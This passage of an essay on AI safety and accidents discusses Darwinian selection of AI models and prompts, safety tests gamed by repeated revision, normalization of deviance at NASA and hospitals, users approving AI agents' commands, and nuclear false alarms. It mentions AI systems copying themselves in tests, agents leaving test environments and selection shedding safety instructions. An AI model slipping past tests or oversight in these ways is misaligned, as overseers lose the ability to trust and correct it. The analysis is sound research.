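In a paper abstract reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn that AI systems may soon evolve in the Darwinian sense. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control the copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Which scenario applies depends on whether we are looking at how developers train models, how customers choose them or how prompts spread.

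Training only partly fits the description. It usually adjusts the parameters of one network, step by step, in whichever direction reduces its errors. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares this to strong selection among the random values the network started with, but notes that nothing creates new variation afterwards. Ordinary training also has no population of competitors that copy themselves.

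Selection can favour whatever a test misses, even without any intention. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each revision has a 10% chance of removing it. A safety test detects the flaw nine times out of ten. Each revision then has a 10% chance of passing without the flaw and a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of passing with it. A developer who makes one revision and abandons the project if it fails has a 9% chance of releasing a dangerous model, while one who keeps revising until something passes has a 47% chance (9/19). This process stops once the model is finished and its parameters are fixed.

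Customers' choices among models come closer to natural selection. A popular model runs as many identical copies, rival models differ from it, and customers abandon the ones they like least. But there are few rivals, each generation takes months, and developers design the next one. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that variation and selection already act on models and prompts during development. He calls this domesticated evolution, because people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts much the same even when AI systems design their successors, because people will at first decide which systems get computing power.

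Breeders can still get something they did not want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Ofria also judged his organisms by their behaviour, and they were far simpler than an AI model.

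Prompts, the written instructions given to a model, fit the conditions best. People and programs copy them from one project to another, edit them and keep the ones that seem to work. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection can change prompts. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All of them used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

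In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or chunk of text, they produced. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right.

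No agent could have planned this, because the experimenters gave no feedback and never told the agents or the model that reworded the prompts how payment worked. Rewording alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. When the experimenters replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, although with only ten runs this rise could have been chance.

Safety precautions use tokens too. If a company keeps whichever agents are cheapest and seem to work, an instruction to check twice before deleting a file could disappear from its prompts without anyone deciding to remove it. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happens in practice. Pilgrim and colleagues built the copying and the bankruptcies into their market and used only one model. A real customer might also notice that nine answers in ten were wrong.

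Prompts also lack the brittleness that Ray saw in computer code. The experiment produced 1,751 evolved prompts, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round. The variation doesn't have to be random, either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, notes that evolving AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design. For instance, an agent might write what it has learned into its successor's prompt.

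Boudry thinks that Müller and colleagues overstate how close a dangerous form of evolution is. They reply that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions, though they accept that the copying did not result from evolution. They also argue that when society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That argument is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence of how soon dangerous evolution could occur. Boudry seems right that people still control most of the copying of models, but they have much less control over prompts, which anyone can copy and edit. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, sensibly propose that regulators assess both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve.

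Even Boudry and Simon Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AI systems could seriously endanger human societies if they competed and reproduced without human supervision.

### Search without a goal

A system can be the product of a search without having a goal. One of Ofria's organisms, for example, stopped replicating when it received the test inputs. It stopped because selection had removed organisms that kept replicating, not because it predicted a result, so it had no goal in the sense used here. If Ofria had reversed the rule, so that the test deleted any organism that failed to replicate, this one would still have stopped and been deleted.

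The population would have adapted to the reversed rule over some generations. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat and its design process together as an agent, and on similar grounds they might count the organisms together with the selection that shaped them. But selection can find a gap in a barrier without making predictions, by trying variants and keeping those that survive.

Except by luck, getting past a well-designed barrier takes some kind of search. Evolution can search over many generations, training can search before a system is released, and a planning system can search while running by comparing the likely results of different actions. The deflationary view allows that AI systems can search, since a chess program can find winning moves whether or not it wants to win.

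The kind of search affects how much warning people get. Failed attempts in evolution are visible, and Ofria could watch replication rates rise. Failures during training happen where the developer could see them, but the developer may not be looking. A planner can reject hundreds of bad ideas without acting on any of them, so the first attempt anyone sees may be the one that works.

AI agents left their test environments in 2026, whether or not they had minds. Defenders of the argument about accidents can reply that an agent that picks its actions by their expected results is goal-directed in the only sense that matters for containment, so the argument never applied to it.

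This reply is correct, but it narrows the reassurance to failures in which nothing searches for a way past the barrier. Besides examining the system that failed, we have to ask whether evolution, training or repeated selection by people has already favored ways past the barrier. The braking taxis still qualify, because nobody had selected their software for getting past a repair. A model that its developer revised repeatedly until it passed a safety test may not qualify, even if the finished model plans nothing.

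Such a model could get past the test that shaped it and still be unable to adapt to a new one. Developers can take advantage of this by reserving some tests whose results they never use to train a model or choose which version to keep. A reserved test loses this advantage once developers revise models until they pass it.

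## People who work around the safeguards

A developer who keeps revising a model until it passes a safety test may undermine the test without meaning to. The people who operate a finished system are often in the same position. They want it to run safely, but they also have work to finish, and safeguards slow them down. They look for quicker ways to do the job, some of which bypass a safeguard. This is a problem for the argument that accidents stay bounded, because nothing has to search for a gap in the safeguards if well-meaning staff have already opened one.

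### How a bypass becomes routine

Suppose a chemical plant requires a second person to check the valves before every transfer, and the check takes ten minutes. One evening the second person is busy, and a worker who is behind schedule starts the transfer anyway. Nothing goes wrong, so skipping the check is easier to justify the next time. After a few months, new employees learn the job without it. Eventually managers stop allowing time for the check when they plan shifts, so anyone who reintroduces it puts the plant behind schedule.

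The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose chapter *System Effects* compares two space shuttle accidents, calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. People gradually come to accept a departure from a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet.

A worker who skips a check learns very little from the lack of accidents. If skipping it causes an accident once in 10,000 times, someone who skips it once on each of 250 working days has a 97.5% chance of getting through the year without one. A company with 200 such workers should expect five accidents a year.

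Extra barriers can hide the danger for longer. In the earlier example, a plant has three independent barriers that each let through one fault in a hundred. With 100 faults a year, it would average one accident every 10,000 years. If staff bypass one barrier, the average rises to one every 100 years, and nobody at the plant is likely to notice the change. If they then bypass a second, it rises to one a year.

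The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload exceeds what staff will accept, or accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the accident boundary, which is usually the hardest of the three to see.

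Rasmussen concluded that avoiding the mistake that sets off an accident may only postpone the accident, because an organisation working that close to the boundary will soon make another mistake. He also thought that safety campaigns move work away from the boundary only while they last. The model gives no way to measure how far an organisation is from the boundary, though, so it is easier to apply after an accident than before one.

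### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty to protect them from the heat. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both came to accept it.

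| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | NASA engineers called the design unacceptable, Thiokol disagreed, and the design stayed |
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring on the second shuttle flight | NASA did not report this at its top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | NASA accepted that the backup ring might not seal | It waived its rule requiring a backup in March 1983 |
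| February 1984 | First rings eroded at two joints on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, hot gas got past first rings | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

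Each review compared new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted rather than with the original expectation of no damage. A commissioner suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that the limit for acceptable erosion had risen as the damage increased. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the case in which the first ring had not sealed.

One of the safety checks probably added to the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to test for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas reach the rings. At the nozzle joints, 12% of flights had heat damage or escaping gas when the test used 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. A change of putty in 1983 might explain some of the increase. NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure could cause erosion, but they raised it because a test at lower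 pressure could miss a bad seal.

On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature at an earlier launch in January 1985. The managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, but they did not compare those flights with the undamaged ones. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and *Challenger* took off at 36°F.

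According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose to study the Challenger launch because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, in which managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. In the archives, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions, which included waivers, and followed it consistently. Vaughan explains that NASA's staff were convinced they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules.

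The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers thought some damage was too unusual to happen again, and they saw other damage so often that it seemed a normal part of flying. NASA stopped flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but let the ambiguous ones continue.

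After the accident, the managers responsible for the decision were transferred or retired early, and NASA rewrote many procedures. Seventeen years later, foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had grown used to that too. The Columbia investigators, who worked with Vaughan, found that the new safety offices still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. The pressures of budget and schedule had also remained after the managers were replaced.

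### Workarounds to bar-code checks in hospitals

*Challenger* became a famous case because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often people work around safeguards when nothing dramatic follows. A safeguard in daily use can help show this. Many hospitals require nurses to scan bar codes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. If the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the doctor's order, the computer warns the nurse, who can change course or override the warning and give a reason.

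Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these checks between 2003 and 2006, mainly at one hospital in the Midwest and four on the East Coast. They watched nurses give medicines, shadowed some of them, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers. They also sat in on staff meetings, analysed how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from the East Coast hospitals.

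They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient or having a second nurse check a high-risk drug. In one, staff recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff added or changed a step. For example, some nurses kept copies of patients' bar codes on clipboards or door frames and scanned those, which saved a trip to the bedside but no longer confirmed who was in the bed.

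The logs covered 307,698 doses, and nurses overrode the check on the medicine for 31,772 of them, or 10.3%. They overrode the check on the patient in 6,035 of 142,203 cases, or 4.2%. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the recorded reason was that the bar code would not scan. Some medicine bar codes were unreadable because a label reminding nurses to scan them covered the code. For 60% of the patient overrides, the recorded reason was a missing or unreadable wristband. Patients had chewed or soaked some of these wristbands.

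Koppel and colleagues point out that these percentages do not measure how often workarounds happen. Overriding the check because a wristband is missing leaves a record of the problem, but if a nurse scans a copy of the barcode on a door frame, the record looks normal. A workaround that removes the protection entirely may therefore not appear in the logs.

None of the workarounds was malicious, and some helped patients, as when a nurse gave an urgent drug without waiting for a faulty scanner. The researchers linked the workarounds to 31 causes, including dead batteries, carts too big for patients' rooms and too few staff. Slow or awkward scanning contributed to 14 of the 15 types of workaround. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the safe procedure easier than the workaround, because telling nurses to follow the rules would do little about most of these causes. Improving the equipment and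 hospital policy reduced several of the workarounds.

A safeguard that people often bypass can still be worth having. Over a later 12-month period, staff at the four East Coast hospitals apparently changed what they were about to do in response to 23,828 warnings. The study did not measure harm to patients, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit the workarounds removed. Such a workaround also puts only a few patients at risk at a time. The hospital evidence supports the claim that ordinary staff create gaps in safeguards, but it gives no reason to expect a very large accident.

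### Approving what an AI agent does

The same habit could have larger effects with AI agents, because millions of people use a few similar products. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to these agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that language models are unreliable, so other software should check their output before it can do anything important, but companies increasingly let it take effect unchecked because it usually works. Temporary shortcuts become normal practice, competition discourages organisations from going back, and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

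The essay offers an analogy and some examples, such as agents that wiped a company's database, but no measurements. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, agrees with it and wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic damage. Willison himself once had a rule against using AI-written code that he could not explain to someone else. In a later article, which *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes, he admits that he no longer reviews every line, even in software that other people will depend on, because the agents have become more reliable.

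Better evidence comes from Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. It traditionally asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the program's proposed plans, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

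To test whether people notice a dangerous request, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

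The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click through. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. It missed 116, and the testers had refused only six of those, so having people review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

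The new check follows the advice from the hospital study, since it requires almost no effort from users and gives them less reason to bypass it. But everyone relies on the same check, so a command it misses for one user could get through for many others. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but they may do this badly if they have lost the habit of reviewing anything.

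Giving an agent more freedom is not always a sign of drift. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That may be a better use of their attention if they can step in before an irreversible action takes effect.

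### When competition refills the role

If one company restores its safeguards, another may take its place. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a process that survives such changes a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

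Critch's main example is an economy that gradually excludes people. Companies start using AI to manage their staff, and the others fall behind. The most automated companies trade mostly with each other because human partners are too slow, and they produce so many cheap goods that nobody has a strong case for stopping them. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch tells several versions of the story, including one where software replaces managers first, one where it replaces engineers first, and one where banks automate themselves to avoid losing business. They all end the same way because competition rewards whichever company or machine produces faster.

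Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and all of them have dropped a safety review that adds 5% to the price. If one firm brings the review back, its customers have a reason to move to the other nine. If a regulator instead closes one firm, its customers have to move. Either way, nearly all of the market ends up with firms that skip the review. Requiring the review at all ten firms would work much better, because no firm could then gain by dropping it.

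Critch recommends this kind of intervention, which changes everyone's incentives, alongside efforts to make each AI system safe. Safety regulation changed everyone's incentives in the steamboat and mining industries.

Someone who believes that accidents without an agent stay small can object that Critch's scenario does involve agents. The companies in it plan, negotiate and defend their factories. If they destroy humanity, the cause is a large number of goal-directed systems, so the scenario is not a counterexample. Critch accepts that the scenario can be described this way. He thinks this description is compatible with one based on competitive pressure, much as chemistry and biology are both correct about the human body.

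The best reply is that people who get around a safeguard need not intend or foresee the outcome. A manager who drops a safety review to match a rival's price wants to cut costs and may sincerely expect no harm. But the manager has looked for a way past a safeguard and found one, so the premise that nothing searches for gaps is false. The defender can still apply the argument to failures in which nobody has a reason to weaken the safeguards. That excludes many real hazards, since people run nearly all hazardous systems under some pressure to save time or money.

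Competition can also undo a repair without any participant wanting the harm, though Carlsmith treats the undoing of repairs as a mark of adversarial harm. Unlike opponents, people who mean no harm will normally stop once they recognise the danger. A nurse who notices that a drug is for someone else will not give it. Some people depart from procedure to prevent harm, as the officers who doubted a nuclear alarm did. Others make things worse while trying to help, like the Knight Capital staff whose failed fix increased the firm's losses. People who mean no harm are most likely to carry on when the danger is hard to see, when the harm will fall on someone else, or when stopping alone would ruin them.

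Critch's stories illustrate how such a process could work, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Their later stages also depend on AI systems that can run an economy and protect it from interference. People could create such an economy by cutting corners, but that alone wouldn't keep it going against human opposition.

### Organisations that kept their discipline

Drift towards an accident is not inevitable. High reliability theory, the rival to Perrow's, grew out of work that Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began in the 1980s. They studied American air traffic control, a large electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

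Aircraft carriers are a particularly good test. Planes take off and land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are barely out of school, and so many people leave each year that their experience is soon lost. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts explain that the crew trains constantly, several people watch each critical step, and even the most junior person on deck must halt flight operations if they see a danger. In Rasmussen's terms, many people are watching for the accident boundary, and any of them can move the work away from it.

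These habits survive as people come and go, so they are themselves a robust agent-agnostic process. Critch makes the same point and agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI developers should learn from such organisations. The robustness of a process is harmful only when the process itself is harmful.

The evidence has two limits. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, and some of those may have been lucky. They also chose organisations with little competition. The Navy has no commercial rivals, and the electricity company had a regulated monopoly that let it pass many of its costs on to customers. AI companies compete, and one that stopped to investigate every small anomaly could fall behind its rivals unless they had to do the same.

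Even a disciplined organisation depends on others. During the ground stop of November 2026, air traffic controllers safely landed the aircraft already in the air, but they could do nothing about the problem on a contractor's network that was disrupting their radar and radio links.

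## False alarms in systems that are already dangerous

Most of the failures described so far did damage by spreading or running for a long time. A false alarm can cause enormous damage without doing either if people or machines are ready to respond to it by releasing a large destructive force.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in the American missile warning system caused false alarms of a nuclear attack, which sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The same fault in a payroll computer would have put wrong figures on some payslips. The severity of such an accident depends on the system it triggers, so a trivial fault can have catastrophic consequences.

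The risk of a false nuclear alarm undermines the premise that an accident has too little within its reach to do civilizational harm, because people have already built the arsenal and keep it ready. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* put the number of American and Russian weapons on high alert in the hundreds. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. A false alarm also doesn't need a gap in the barriers, because it reaches decision-makers by the same route as a real one.

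Leaders who ordered a retaliatory strike would be agents with a goal, but their goal would be to defend their country. Nobody would be looking for a way to start a war by mistake. Preventing the war would depend on someone recognising the error in time.

### How the United States checked for an attack

The American system used satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars that tracked the missile itself. Because these rely on different physical effects, a natural event that causes a false alarm in one will usually not cause one in the other. The warnings went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which judged whether an attack was under way; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the military command centre in the Pentagon; and that centre's backup.

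*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of emergency conference call. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls at the lowest level and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second level, which brought in senior commanders. No alarm had ever reached the third, which would bring in the president.

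One of those four came on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, was on the call. His memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) describes how chilling it was to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to call in the defense secretary and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, but the officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

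### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

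A president would have had about three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the alarm was stopped because the satellites and some of the radars sent their data straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see that these sensors were working normally and had detected no such attack. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response, but the president was not aboard.

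### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip sometimes replaced random zeros with 2s. False counts first appeared on 28 May 1980, but only for a few seconds at two command posts, and nobody started a conference call. They came back on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m., when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD's staff could not see these numbers, because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

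Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. Yet it took 33 minutes to end the alert. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig reconstructs the sequence on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). About three minutes after the first false reading, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing. Twenty-one minutes after that, the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the call to the second level, which set off further routine precautions, including the takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific.

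The senators describe this second-level call as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that description far too generous, since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier.

On 6 June, NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault when the false numbers reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference call ended.

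NORAD then took the missile counts out of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, later put the cost of fixing the chip problem and the test procedures at more than $16 million.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The satellites had entered service that year to extend the Soviet Union's warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30.

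The most likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

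Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and he reported the alarm as false. An alert had already gone to the general staff automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000).

Some accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Chatham House argues that the alarm could very easily have led to one, partly because both sides kept their weapons close to hair-trigger alert. Podvig disagrees in an earlier post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). Soviet plans called for retaliating after absorbing an attack, or at most for launching while one was under way. In both cases, he writes, the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, and they would at most have sent a preliminary command to prepare the forces for retaliation.

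Podvig's view seems better supported because it rests on how Soviet forces planned to respond rather than on the assumption that they worked like the American ones. He still thinks Petrov deserves praise, since Petrov could not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew did not know about it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (2022). A Russian general quoted by the Nuclear Museum said that on a different trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, the distance to Moscow.

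Russian leaders would have had at most about 15 minutes if the warning came from radar alone, and probably less for a missile fired from nearby waters. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the device for authorising a launch. Military leaders kept Yeltsin informed until the rocket had passed its highest point (Postol, 2015).

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. Relations between Russia and the West were good at the time, which made a surprise attack hard to believe.

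### Did the safeguards work?

After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the warning system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater also concluded in 1980 that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged that the computers were wrong. Sending crews to their aircraft was a precaution SAC could reverse, and the bombers could not have attacked without further orders from senior leaders.

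This reading has considerable merit. Independent checks worked as designed in November 1979 and June 1980, when the sensors contradicted NORAD's computers and the people responsible recognised each alarm as false.

Other official accounts are less reassuring. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concludes that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, the agency said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

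The political scientist Scott Sagan makes the fullest case for concern in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which treats the alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual instead of the design of the command system. The outcome could also have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or the two countries had been in a crisis.

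Events soon supported Sagan's point about learning. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. This may have been true of that fault, but less than seven months later a different one put another false attack on the screens.

Good information also did not always reach the people who needed it. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and included a display of 2,020 missiles. If so, Brzezinski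 was preparing to wake the president over an alarm that officers at the command posts already thought was false.

Each side's precautions could also have alarmed the other. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert level in response, which American officers would then see. A defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If each alert caused more than one further alert on average, a false alarm could become a self-propagating failure.

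These alarms are good evidence that the checks can catch an implausible warning outside a crisis, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a convincing one during a crisis. Tensions were high in September 1983, but Petrov had the advantage that the supposed attack was implausibly small.

### Estimating the yearly risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, estimated how often such an alarm might lead to war. By *inadvertent* war they mean that one country wrongly concludes it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In its simplest form, their model gives the yearly rate of such wars as

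λ × p₁ × p₂,

where λ is the number of serious false alarms a year, p₁ is the probability that one reaches the country's leader as a credible attack, and p₂ is the probability that the leader then orders a launch. The model adds up the rates for both countries, for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary false alarms as well as nuclear terrorism that looks like a missile strike.

Nobody knows the true values, so the model draws them at random from plausible ranges and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. A preprint from June 2013 gives these yearly probabilities:

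| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch even in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, so these figures mainly show how uncertain the risk is. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number.

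The least certain input may be p₂, because no leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm. The model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which nobody launched. After n such cases, the average estimate is

1 / (n + 2).

Barrett and colleagues know of one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket incident. Based on that single case, the average estimate of the chance that a leader considering such a response would launch is one in three. That looks far too high for a calm period like 1995, but one case is too few to rule it out.

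The model also uses false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983, because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. It assumes that Russian procedures are broadly like American ones. If Russia would still wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, as Podvig says the Soviet Union would have, much of the Russian share of the risk disappears.

The absence of an inadvertent war so far is only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the risk had been 2% a year since 1975, when the model assumes current procedures began, the chance of reaching 2012 without such a war would have been about 47% (0.98³⁷ ≈ 0.47).

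### Why a crisis weakens the checks

Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 occurs about once every 50 years and lasts two to four weeks. In their main estimate, these weeks account for about half of the total risk.

A crisis can make the checks against false alarms less independent. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the other side's intentions. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In calm times, a false warning at that level would require both a satellite and a radar to be wrong, but in a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough.

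The other reason is time. In a crisis, the model treats even a low-level alarm as a possible attack if nobody has explained it before the leader has to decide. If explaining a false alarm takes y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

e^(−w/y).

Suppose y is two minutes. The American records show an average of 143 low-level alarms a year, or about eight in a three-week crisis. With 12 minutes to decide, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the eight is still unexplained at its deadline. With six minutes, the chance is about one in three.

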